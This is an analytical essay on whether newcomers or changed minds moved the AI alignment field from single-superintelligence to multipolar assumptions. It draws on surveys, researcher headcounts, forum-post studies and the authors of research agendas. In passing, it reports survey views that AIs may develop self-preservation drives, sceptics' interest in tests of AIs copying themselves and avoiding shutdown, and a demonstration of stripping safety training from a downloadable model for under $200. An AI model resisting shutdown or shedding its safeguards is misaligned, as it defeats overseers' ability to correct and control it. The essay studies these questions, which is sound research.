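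A five-point gap can't explain much. If policy people had gone from none of the field to half of it, and everyone had kept their views, the average estimate for war would have risen by only 2.5 points. The gap is also weak evidence of whether people expected one powerful AI or many, because the failures that worried technical people can happen with either.

An older survey included a question closer to the argument for a single dominant AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of matching people in most professions. The median answer was 15% among people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence and 10% among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. It was 5% in each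 of the other two groups, the hundred most-cited AI authors and members of the Greek association for AI.

Mainstream AI researchers were thus already more doubtful of a rapid jump than the enthusiasts before the alignment field began to grow, as the "new people" explanation requires. But the enthusiasts also thought a jump unlikely. Replacing all of them with highly cited academics would have lowered the median estimate from 15% to 5%. The comparison is loose because none of the four groups consisted of alignment researchers, and only 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association replied.

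*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a more recent survey, which can be used to compare the effects of profession and of knowing the arguments. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 answered. About two thirds were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge. The respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that anyone could switch off an AI that behaved badly. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks.

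Some of these beliefs differed widely by profession. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the claim that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, while academics averaged 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. The groups were much closer on whether AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation, with safety researchers averaging 3.7 and the other two groups 3.4.

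Familiarity with the arguments made less difference. Field asked how well people knew instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less likely to trust the off switch, but the correlation was only −0.30, so familiarity accounted for about 9% of the variation in answers. Field suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who are already worried may equally read more about the subject.

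Field gave each participant one of four short texts and asked for their views before and after reading it. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence that arguments don't change people's views, since few people give up a worldview after five minutes of reading. The large gap between professions doesn't show that training shapes belief either, because people who already fear AI have a reason to become safety researchers.

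The survey had no question about the number of AI systems, so any evidence it offers on that subject is indirect. If AIs are only tools, the danger comes from the people who use them, and there may be many. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Christiano had noticed a similar concern, about who should have power, outside the alignment community.

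### Surveys that asked about competing developers

Surveys of alignment researchers are scarce. In *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), the research group AI Impacts knew of only two that covered experts in AI safety and governance. One was the 2020 survey of scenarios. The other, on the size of the risk, drew 44 replies from about 117 people. Surveys of AI researchers in general are much larger, but their questions tend not to distinguish between one system and many. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports median estimates of 5% or 10% for several versions of a question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. One version attributed the disaster to people's inability to control "future advanced AI systems", which could mean a single superintelligence or many competing agents.

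*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) reports an online survey on how many developers would lead. It described three outcomes: advanced AI is cheap and openly shared, several large companies keep pace with one another, or one organisation has a significant lead. The 79 sets of likelihood ratings came from a group that included staff at AI companies, machine-learning researchers, and risk analysts in defence and intelligence. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average likelihood rating was 66 for several companies, 49 for open sharing and 38 for one organisation. Respondents expected a single leader to have much more serious consequences for security and stability, with an impact score of 75, against 56 for several companies.

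Respondents were told to judge plausibility rather than make forecasts, and their ratings add up to 153, so the ratings aren't probabilities. They are still the clearest sign that, by 2022, people interested in AI risk found a multipolar outcome more plausible than a single winner. The survey was taken only once, so it can't support Kilian and colleagues' view that the low ratings for a single leader and a fast takeoff showed researchers gradually finding flaws in the standard arguments. The same people might have given the same ratings ten years earlier. The results were broken down only by self-rated expertise, so they don't show whether machine-learning researchers and safety researchers differed.

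By 2026 the questions had moved on to priorities. In February, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which also covered the use of resources. Of these, 43 wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to takeover by misaligned AI, almost entirely because of those who expected AGI after 2032. A permanent dictatorship with obedient AIs is a singleton in Bostrom's original sense, and people who fear one must think that a single power could still take control, so these results shouldn't be counted as a move to the many-system framing.

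The organisers broke the answers down by when people expected AGI, but didn't report them by background or year of entry. Commenters also disputed who had been at the summit. One guessed that the circles invited made up about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another listed several groups outside the main one, including a loosely defined "multi-agent/sociopolitical" cluster that they said they belonged to. If this cluster was underrepresented, the survey missed some of the people most likely to assume many systems.

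In June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, by Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether competition in multipolar worlds would destroy more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. Dawn Drescher agreed as strongly as the scale allowed, and wrote that the world was heading for a multipolar outcome in which extreme suffering was far more likely. Ozzie Gooen was more hopeful, arguing that reasonable parties could have smart AIs negotiate for them. Drescher both expects a world with many powers and dreads it, as Wei Dai recalled that early writers did. Drescher's vote alone would not show that expectation, because the poll asked how bad multipolar worlds would be, not how likely they are.

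### Eight weeks of argument

Many researchers did lower their estimates, which raises the question of whether arguments could have persuaded them. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an unusually thorough test of persuasion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the test, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The eleven concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well.

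The participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

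Even the five-point fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the policy response to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take notice. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which is closer to being persuaded by an argument.

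This result makes it hard to believe that good arguments alone would quickly change settled views. It is weaker evidence about alignment researchers, who had years to think and shared many premises, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed. The participants were also debating the size of the risk, and someone can change their view of takeoff or competition without changing their overall risk estimate.

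The sceptics were mostly unpersuaded by theoretical arguments, but said they would become more worried if tests showed that AIs could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If alignment researchers are at all similar, seeing several companies build comparable systems may have done more than any essay to make them expect many systems.

For both groups, one of the most informative predictions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because a change of mind by people the participants trusted would be a sign of surprising new information, though deference could also play a part. Either way, the effect of new people is hard to separate from the effect of established researchers changing their minds. A newcomer who assumes there will be many powerful AI systems can change an established researcher's view by becoming a trusted colleague,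 and a survey would record only the established researcher's change of view.

### A question that would settle the matter

None of these surveys recorded the same alignment researchers' answers to the same question about the number of leading AI systems at two dates. A suitable question would be: "When AI first becomes powerful enough to threaten human control, will one developer be too far ahead for any rival to challenge, will several developers be close together, or will such systems be widely available? Give probabilities that add up to 100%." Respondents would also say which of these situations their own research assumes and which they would prefer. The organisers would need to know each person's discipline, source of funding and the year they entered the field, and would have to keep surveying people who leave it.

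The closest substitute for a 2014 survey would be to ask people who were in the field then what they expected, and to check their answers against what they wrote at the time. If Clarke and colleagues recorded when their respondents joined the field, a simpler option would be to sort the 69% by year of entry. If most respondents who joined before 2014 also lowered their estimates, the original community did change its mind about Bostrom's scenario. If those who lowered their estimates mostly joined later, Ngo's newcomers would be the better explanation.

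## Counts of researchers, posts and papers

Counts of people and papers avoid some of the problems with surveys. They don't depend on anyone replying, and they can cover years when nobody was running surveys. They can show how fast the field grew and what researchers worked on, but not what researchers believed, unless they wrote it down.

### How fast the field grew

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100, so the technical workforce seems to have doubled in three years and the non-technical workforce to have grown fivefold.

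The technical side of the field grew faster from around 2020. Of the roughly 70 technical organisations on McAleese's list, only 13 started before 2020, and about four fifths of the full-time-equivalent technical staff in 2025 were at organisations that started later. Ngo and Dai were already discussing the shift in the field's arguments in 2019, so most of this recruitment came too late to have started the shift, though it could have taken the shift further.

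New organisations don't always contain new people. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which accounts for 40 of the technical FTEs. McAleese's technical list has MIRI closing in 2024, and the non-technical list has it starting as an advocacy group the same year. Anyone who stayed at MIRI through that change would look like a departure from the technical list and an arrival on the non-technical one.

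The estimates are also rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess at its size. For earlier years, he assumed that every organisation had always been as big as it is now, so his figures include 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind from 2010, the year the company began. He estimated about 50 technical FTEs for 2015, but a commenter who was around at the time guessed there were at most 30 people. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

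McAleese's 2022 analysis covered fewer organisations and used a different method, which assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. His later version raised the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 from under 50 to over 100. Another commenter noticed that the revisions always went upwards, and suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had been doing relevant work for years. McAleese thought that the added organisations and the new method were both partly responsible. To the extent that the commenter is right, some of the apparent growth came from counting people who were already in the field.

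### What a different mix of professions could do

McAleese estimates that the non-technical share of the field rose from 25% in 2022 to about 45% in 2025. Policy researchers probably assume many systems more readily than technical researchers do, because they study competing companies and governments. If they were 30 percentage points more likely to assume this, and nobody in either group changed their mind, the 20-point rise in the non-technical share would have increased the share of the whole field that assumes many systems by about 6 points (30% of 20).

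Nobody has measured the real gap. The closest evidence is the 2020 survey of catastrophe scenarios, in which policy and technical people differed by roughly five points. That survey covered the causes of a catastrophe, not the number of AI systems. If the gap were that small, the new mix would have moved the average by only one point.

The mix of technical and non-technical staff may also have changed much less than the estimates suggest. The non-technical organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 now have 294 FTEs, almost three times McAleese's estimate of the non-technical total for that year. The technical organisations that existed in 2022 now have 386. If both kinds have grown at the same rate since then, the non-technical share was already 43% in 2022 and has hardly changed. If the non-technical ones grew faster, the 2022 share was lower. The table shows how much the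 average would change in each case.

| Gap between non-technical and technical researchers | Rise in the average if the non-technical share went from 25% to 45% | Rise in the average if it went from 43% to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 30 points | 6.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 50 points | 10.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 points | 20.5 points | 1.5 points |

The last row is an upper limit, in which every non-technical researcher assumes many systems and no technical researcher does. Google Scholar profiles offer some further evidence that governance work expanded. McAleese found 45 researchers with an "AI governance" tag in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. But people choose their own tags, so the increase could include political scientists who had already studied technology treaties for twenty years.

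Newcomers could also have changed the average without changing the mix of professions, because young technical researchers may think differently from older ones. If the field grew from 400 to 1,100 people and nobody left, newcomers made up 64% of it by 2025. A gap of 30 points between newcomers and established researchers would then have raised the average by 19 points. If only people at organisations that started after 2022 count as newcomers, they made up at least 38% of the field, and the same gap would have raised the average by at least 11 points. The "new people" explanation therefore depends much less on how many newcomers work on policy than on how newcomers in general differ from established researchers, which nobody has measured either.

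All these calculations cover 2022 to 2025, the last few years of the change. McAleese's method can't show the mix in 2015, because it uses current staff numbers for the few organisations that existed then.

### How many people specialise in many systems

The headcounts also help show how large the change was. McAleese put each technical organisation in a single category, with only two under "multi-agent alignment": computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's research group, with 8 FTEs, and a company called Softmax, with 3. Together they account for 11 of about 600 FTEs, or less than 2%.

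This count is probably too low. McAleese puts anyone at DeepMind who studies groups of AIs under "miscellaneous" with the rest of its technical safety staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, is on neither of McAleese's lists.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorted the field by topic instead of by organisation. The reviewers went through a year of papers and forum posts and described dozens of research agendas, spending about two hours on each. They left out policy, strategy and misuse. Six of the agendas come under the heading "Multi-agent first", which is broader than it sounds. One, *Aligned to who?*, covers ways to take account of different human values, cultures and communities, which would be a problem even for a single AI that served everyone. Yudkowsky had to deflect nearly the same question before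 OpenAI existed. Another, *Aligning what?*, covers aligning things other than individual AIs, such as institutions, markets and the separate drives within one AI.

| Agenda | What it studies | Estimated FTEs | Does it need several AIs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Game theory and other models of how AIs behave together | 10 | Yes |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Ways to test and audit groups of AIs | 10–15 | Yes |
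| *Aligning what?* | Institutions, markets, cultures and drives within an AI | 5–10 | Partly |
| *Aligned to who?* | Differing human values and communities | 5–15 | No |
| Aligning to the social contract | Civic rules that people with different values could accept | 5–10 | No |
| Aligning to context | AIs that fit into existing human practices | 5 | No |

The six estimates add up to between 40 and 65 FTEs. The two agendas that clearly need several AIs have 20 to 25, but even this may count some people twice, because seven of the nine researchers named under "tools" also appear under "theory". The full total is roughly 7% to 11% of McAleese's 600 technical FTEs, and the total for the two agendas is roughly 3% to 4%. These percentages are only a guide, since Arb Research and McAleese defined the field differently.

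Publications give a similar result. The review lists 62 outputs under "Multi-agent first", or roughly 8% of its about 800 links, and 24 of those outputs, or 3% of all links, belong to the two narrower agendas. Both shares are below Christiano's 2021 guess of 10% to 20% for the rationality and effective altruism communities. His guess covered a wider range of work, so the difference isn't good evidence that the share fell, but the counts don't suggest that specialists took over the field either.

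The labels are far from perfect. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about competition among companies and states that use AI, but it is listed under *Aligned to who?*, an agenda that doesn't need several AIs. Moving a few such papers would raise the narrower figure by only about a percentage point. By any of these counts, around nine tenths of technical safety research in 2025 didn't focus on systems of several AIs.

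Other researchers' assumptions could have changed a lot even if few people specialise in multi-agent work. Much AI safety research studies one system at a time but assumes that there will be others. McAleese's list has about 100 FTEs at three organisations that specialise in evaluations, or tests of what AI models can do and how they behave: METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. McAleese dates all three to 2023, and they test models from several companies. Their work would make little sense if people expected one developer to leave the others far behind. But the researchers usually examine a single model, so nobody would class them as multi-agent specialists, and a list of topics can't show that they assume there will be several developers.

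Arb Research's reviewers described "traditional AGI safety" as concerned with idealised decision theory and individual agents. They justified the theory agenda by saying that strategic AIs might well appear first in a world full of other AIs, and thought this might already be happening. Their description supports the view that the specialists had a single-agent tradition to depart from, though the reviewers were summarising the case made by people who wanted to move away from it.

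### What LessWrong users wrote about after ChatGPT

Forum posts might reveal assumptions that job categories don't show, because people who write about risk usually have to describe how things would go wrong. Researchers examined 884 LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They distinguished "abstract" risk, such as a future superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal, from "tangible" risk, such as criminals using today's models to write malware.

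A language model sorted the posts by measuring which set of example sentences each post resembled more, with 32 sentences written for each kind of risk. Three people classified a sample of 40 posts by hand and settled their disagreements. The model agreed with their final answers 85% of the time.

The share of posts about tangible risk rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. The researchers thought that this overstated the change, because most posts discussed both tangible and abstract risk. They also scored each post from −1 (wholly abstract) to 1 (wholly tangible). The average score moved by only 0.04, even among the posts that the program classified with most confidence, which made up a little over half of the total.

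This is good evidence that a public event can quickly change what a community writes about. It is much weaker evidence about how many AI systems its members expected, since abstract and tangible don't correspond to one and many. An essay on a war between two superintelligences would count as abstract, while a post on how to trick ChatGPT into giving dangerous instructions would count as tangible, though it involves only one AI. One of the researchers' examples of tangible risk was a demonstration that anyone could strip the safety training from a downloadable model for under $200. That example involves many people who might misuse a model, but it implies nothing about whether one superintelligence will eventually dominate.

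The researchers also asked whether the same people wrote both kinds of post. They found that 94% of authors had written at least one of each when the count included posts that the program found hard to classify, but this fell to 2.3% when they counted only the clearest posts. They concluded that LessWrong users shared one discussion and hadn't split into camps.

Neither figure is strong evidence. The collection had about 450 authors, who wrote roughly two posts each on average. For 94% of them to have written both kinds, almost every author would have needed to write exactly two posts, one abstract and one tangible. That is hard to believe of a forum where some people post constantly and others post once. The calculation may have left out some authors or used a looser definition of overlap. The 2.3% figure is misleadingly low. The stricter threshold removes most posts, so many authors have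 only one left and can't count as having written both kinds, whatever their interests.

Even a reliable overlap of 94% wouldn't show that anyone changed their mind, because an author could have been writing both kinds of post since long before ChatGPT. New authors could also account for the whole rise. If they wrote a third of the later posts, and 61.5% of those posts were about tangible risk, the total would reach 39.5% with the established authors still at 28.5%. The researchers could check this with their existing data by calculating the second-year figure separately for authors who had already posted in the first year.

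### How far academics mixed with the older community

Academics could have changed the field's average view by joining it in large numbers or by being counted as part of it. If they worked closely with the older alignment community, the two groups could also have changed each other's minds. Studies of publications give some idea of whether they did work closely, though none was designed to answer that question.

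Academic interest grew at about the right time to help explain the shift. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched publication databases for papers up to 2019 and found a significant rise in AI safety research from 2015, but hardly any work on AI policy until 2018. Papers often take a year or two to appear, and policy researchers may have been influential before they published, but it is difficult to credit them with a shift that people were already discussing in 2019.

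Most of the academic papers were about other subjects. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the number of such papers had grown since 2016. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled images that confuse a classifier. The smallest of the eight groups of risks was "undesirable behavior", which included AIs that modify themselves and the few papers on malevolent superintelligence. Multi-agent learning was one of several lines of work on training safer agents.

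These academics mostly studied how to make a particular program reliable. They didn't bring the idea of a single superintelligence or of a society of powerful AIs, and their papers would look much the same whichever future they expected. This agrees with Christiano's low estimate for NeurIPS and makes it less likely that machine-learning academics introduced the many-system framing as a research topic.

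But the result depends heavily on where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh drew the boundary of AI safety. They searched for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, so a statistician's paper on classifiers robust to outliers could qualify. They argue that this work belongs to AI safety and that the field shouldn't be defined by existential risk. If that definition prevailed, the field's average view would change immediately, because the field would include hundreds of people who had never thought about a singleton. Their search also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the older community publishes.

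Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, did include the Alignment Forum. They analysed 2,138 forum posts and 707 preprints (papers posted online without waiting for a journal), which a program sorted into five clusters. Theory and governance appeared mostly on the forum, and applied work mostly in preprints. It seems that by 2022, people doing practical work on machine learning and people theorising about future AI were to some extent writing in different places.

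Kirchner and colleagues found that governance was one of the forum's subjects, which counts slightly against the "new people" explanation. If governance researchers had brought their assumptions in from outside, we might expect to find their work mainly in outside publications. But the collection was made up of forum posts and preprints, so it would miss an international lawyer who published only in law journals. The finding may just reflect where Kirchner and colleagues looked.

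*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the best evidence on who works with whom. It covers 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, and uses keywords to divide the papers into safety, ethics and a mixture of the two. AI ethics research is mainly about present harms such as bias, and it often examines whose interests a system serves. Newcomers from this field might be expected to assume that there are many parties with different aims.

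Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, either safety or ethics. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the field labels at random. This makes it unlikely that large numbers of ethics researchers changed safety researchers' minds by working with them, though safety researchers could still have read their papers or argued with them online.

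The division is less complete than the 83% suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the two groups depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between them. But the figure was still 53% when the labels were random, so nearly all of that concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, and very little from the divide between safety and ethics.

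Roytburg and Miller's study can't show how far machine-learning academics mixed with the older alignment community, because it puts both under "safety". A paper that a professor who had never heard of LessWrong wrote with a former MIRI researcher would count as a collaboration within one group. They also removed from the network the 78% of authors who had only one paper, many of whom were presumably newcomers. Their data begin in 2020, several years after the change had started.

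### A count that would test the explanations

A direct test would require reading what researchers wrote and recording how many powerful AIs they assumed. Until recently, this would have taken a team years. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes how one person used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read and summarise close to 4,000 papers in about a month, recording each paper's authors and year. The same approach could be used to record whether each paper assumes one leading AI, assumes several, or leaves the number unclear.

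That database isn't suitable as it stands. It starts in 2020, when the change was well under way. Its creator began with about 350 papers and added others that cited at least three of them, so it favours work connected to the original selection and contains few blog posts, which matter most for the early years. Kirchner and colleagues' public collection could fill part of the gap.

The count should start in about 2010 and use the same list of forums, journals and conferences throughout, so that changes in which sources are included don't distort the result. For each work, a reader or an AI would separately record how many powerful AIs the author expects, how many the research problem involves, and how many the author would prefer. "Not stated" would have to be an option, and it would probably be the most common answer. People should check a sample by hand without knowing who wrote each work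 or when.

The results should be counted by author. A count of papers would give a professor with forty papers forty times the weight of someone who wrote one influential essay, and the creator of the Claude database thinks most of its papers are not substantive. The count would also need the dates of each author's first work in an alignment venue and first work on many systems anywhere. An author who worked on many systems much earlier either brought the subject with them or was included as the field grew, while one who did so later took the subject up after joining.

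One could then compare, say, 2012 to 2015 with 2022 to 2025 and divide the change between researchers who stayed in the field and those who entered it. If no more than 30 or so people were working on existential risk from AI in 2015, one researcher could read everything they have published since and note when each of them began to assume many systems, if they ever did. But by Critch's account, some of them deliberately avoided writing about the subject, so a count would date their change to the year they began writing about it.

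## Who wrote the main many-system research agendas

Until somebody makes such a count, we can get a partial answer from six well-known research agendas and essays published between 2019 and 2025. They set out problems involving many AI systems for other researchers to work on, and a good deal is known about who wrote them. If newcomers changed the field's assumptions, we should expect newcomers to have written most of these documents, or at least the earliest.

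It also matters whether the newcomers originated the framing, by being among the first to argue that many powerful AIs would pose dangers of their own, or spread it, by giving other researchers the methods, jobs or confidence to work on it. A line of research can owe most of its size to newcomers and still rest on an idea that established researchers already had.

### What the agendas assume

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, written mainly by Jesse Clifton, appeared first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, began posting it on LessWrong in December 2019. The centre thought that threats from powerful AIs, or from people using them, might be among the largest sources of future suffering. A threat takes at least two parties, so the centre had a reason to study several systems even if it thought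 a single dominant AI more likely. Clifton left open whether the world would be unipolar or multipolar, and listed the question as a topic for research.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, forecast that a world with one person in charge of one powerful AI will probably soon have many people in charge of many AIs. They called this the multiplicity thesis. Suppose that one company learns how to make a powerful AI do what the company wants. Outsiders will then want a share of the control, and the company's founders may quarrel over how to use the AI. The company can make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories that see what the AI can do will try to build their own. The forecast depends on these changes having time to happen, which they might not if the first AI quickly gained a decisive strategic advantage.

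Critch and Krueger were less sure that anyone needed to prepare in advance. Countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, so perhaps people would also manage to coordinate their use of AI. But competing trading algorithms had contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and generals went into the First World War without understanding what their new weapons would do. They recommended preparation as a precaution, without predicting the outcome. Only four of their 29 research directions concern many people and many AIs, while twelve concern one person and one AI.

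In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues largely assumed there would be many agents. Companies were already putting AI into cars and customer service, and an AI that acts for one person will affect others. A self-driving car, for example, may have to persuade another car to let it change lanes. They called getting an AI to serve its owner a "vertical" problem, and getting parties with different interests to cooperate a "horizontal" one. They worked on the horizontal problem and mostly left alignment to others.

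Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which humanity dies out and no one AI or person is to blame. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the most automated ones increasingly trade with each other. They end up using the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In one version of the story managers lose their jobs before engineers, in another engineers go first, and in a third the banks automate too instead of being left behind. All three end the same way because competition rewards whichever company automates next. Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down any particular AI might not be enough.

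Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also relied on competition, and assumed that AI would spread through society without any sudden jump in capability. They argued that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Having the state redistribute the companies' profits could make matters worse, since people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, although the competitors in this argument are companies and states as much as AIs.

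In their 2025 report on multi-agent risks, Hammond and colleagues expected many agents for commercial reasons. Agents that can act and adapt without waiting for a person will have an advantage over systems that can't, and a company that has paid to train a model can run millions of copies of it, though a singleton could do that too. The report excluded any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single AI, and so left out alignment.

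By 2026 this way of thinking had attracted critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) responds to the agendas rather than proposing one. It treats gradual disempowerment as a new class of scenario, distinct from the sudden takeovers described by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and examines what such scenarios leave out.

### The authors' careers

Critch had the closest ties to the original alignment community. He had helped found the Center for Applied Rationality and had been a research fellow at MIRI. But he had also worked at Jane Street, a trading firm, where he designed or ran algorithms that traded shares against other people's algorithms, so some of his assumptions may have come from outside the alignment community. His co-author on ARCHES, David Krueger, was at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal.

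Clifton was a newcomer. The Center on Long-Term Risk hired him part-time while he was doing a doctorate in statistics at North Carolina State University, according to its *Our plans for 2020*. But his agenda developed an interest the group already had, since Torges and Vollmer had promised in *Our plans for 2019* to continue its research on bargaining between AIs.

The group had been on the edge of the field. Until 2018, people who worried mainly about astronomical suffering had worked little with those who worried mainly about extinction, though both were concerned about AI. The centre spent several years trying to bring them together. To the extent that it succeeded, the alignment field gained a body of many-system research by widening its boundary to include neighbouring researchers.

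Allan Dafoe, the lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, is the best example of a newcomer who brought an existing view to the field. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he began his academic career studying technological determinism, the question of how far technology shapes society regardless of what people want, and then studied war and peace between great powers. He had come to think that new technology only makes changes possible, and that military and economic competition pushes people to make them. If one group gains an advantage by adopting a technology, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose ground. This is a theory about many competing parties, and Dafoe worked on it before he became known for work on AI.

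He later became founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. All seven of his co-authors worked at DeepMind, and most of the team had a background in multi-agent research, the study of how several programs or robots behave together.

The table sorts the agendas by whether their authors were already part of the alignment community by the mid-2010s. Someone who joined in 2017 therefore counts as an entrant, even if they were well established by 2020.

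| Group | Agenda | Training and earlier work | Entry into the field and work on single systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | ARCHES (2020) | Critch: mathematics and finance. Krueger: machine learning | Critch had been at MIRI, which studied single AIs |
| Insiders | Critch's post on multipolar failure (2021) | As above, with interdisciplinary advice from Thomas Krendl Gilbert | As above |
| Entrants | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) | Dafoe: social science. Most of the team: multi-agent research | Dafoe was advising others on careers in AI governance by 2018; most of the others came from work on many agents |
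| Mixed | *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019) | Clifton: statistics | Clifton was a recent hire in a group that already studied AI bargaining |
| Mixed | *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | Duvenaud: computer science. Others came from research institutes and the forecasting company Metaculus | Krueger had co-written ARCHES; Duvenaud had worked on keeping single AIs under control |
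| Mixed | *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) | 44 authors, more than half with university posts | Clifton and three of Dafoe's co-authors took part, along with people from laboratories that mostly study single AIs |

Some of these labels are debatable. If Krueger counts as a newcomer, ARCHES belongs with the mixed teams, and Critch's post is the only agenda written by an insider alone. Even then, newcomers wouldn't be responsible for the idea, because Critch had spent years trying to interest other people in it.

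Counting authors would be misleading. The six documents have 55 authors between them, if Clifton counts as the only author of his agenda, and 44 of them are listed on the 2025 report on multi-agent risks. By then, the subject had its own foundation and several earlier agendas. Eight of the eleven people who wrote the three agendas of 2019 and 2020 wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Newcomers were therefore a majority of the early authors too, but mainly because one of the three teams was much larger than the others.

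Seven of the 55 people worked on two of the six documents. Critch and Krueger each worked on ARCHES and then on a later agenda. Clifton, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson each worked on an early agenda and then on the 2025 report, and Jan Kulveit worked on both documents from 2025. The six agendas are therefore not independent cases of researchers deciding to study many systems.

### Dafoe's three perspectives

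A few months before *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* appeared, Dafoe described three ways of thinking about advanced AI in *AI Governance* (2020). From the *superintelligence* perspective, the main problem is one AI agent, or perhaps a few, vastly more capable than people. Dafoe thought this perspective was most useful if AI improves very quickly, and he associated it with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among others.

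In the *AI ecology* view, the world fills up with many kinds of AI systems. Some behave like agents, and others are more like services or companies. Together, or with people, they become better at important tasks than people could be without them, and none of them has to be a superintelligence.

In the third perspective, AI is a *general purpose technology*, like steam power or electricity. Even fairly ordinary AI could reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheaper or upset the balance between nuclear powers. For example, better undersea sensors and satellite images could make it easier to find another country's nuclear weapons, and give that country a reason to use them before it loses them. Dafoe said this perspective was the closest of the three to what most economists and policy analysts say.

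That remark links researchers' disciplines to their assumptions more clearly than any other statement in the debate. It suggests that new people could have changed the field by bringing their discipline's assumptions with them. Economists usually study technologies that many firms buy and sell, so those who joined would have expected AI to spread in the same way, whether or not they had read any of the arguments about superintelligence.

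The remark is only Dafoe's impression. He was comparing three perspectives, and the closest of the three may still not be very close. He was also describing economists and policy analysts in general, and those who choose to work on existential risk may be unusual. Someone who compares AI with electricity is used to thinking about many users and suppliers but may never have considered whether one AI could take over the world, so the comparison isn't a forecast that no singleton will form.

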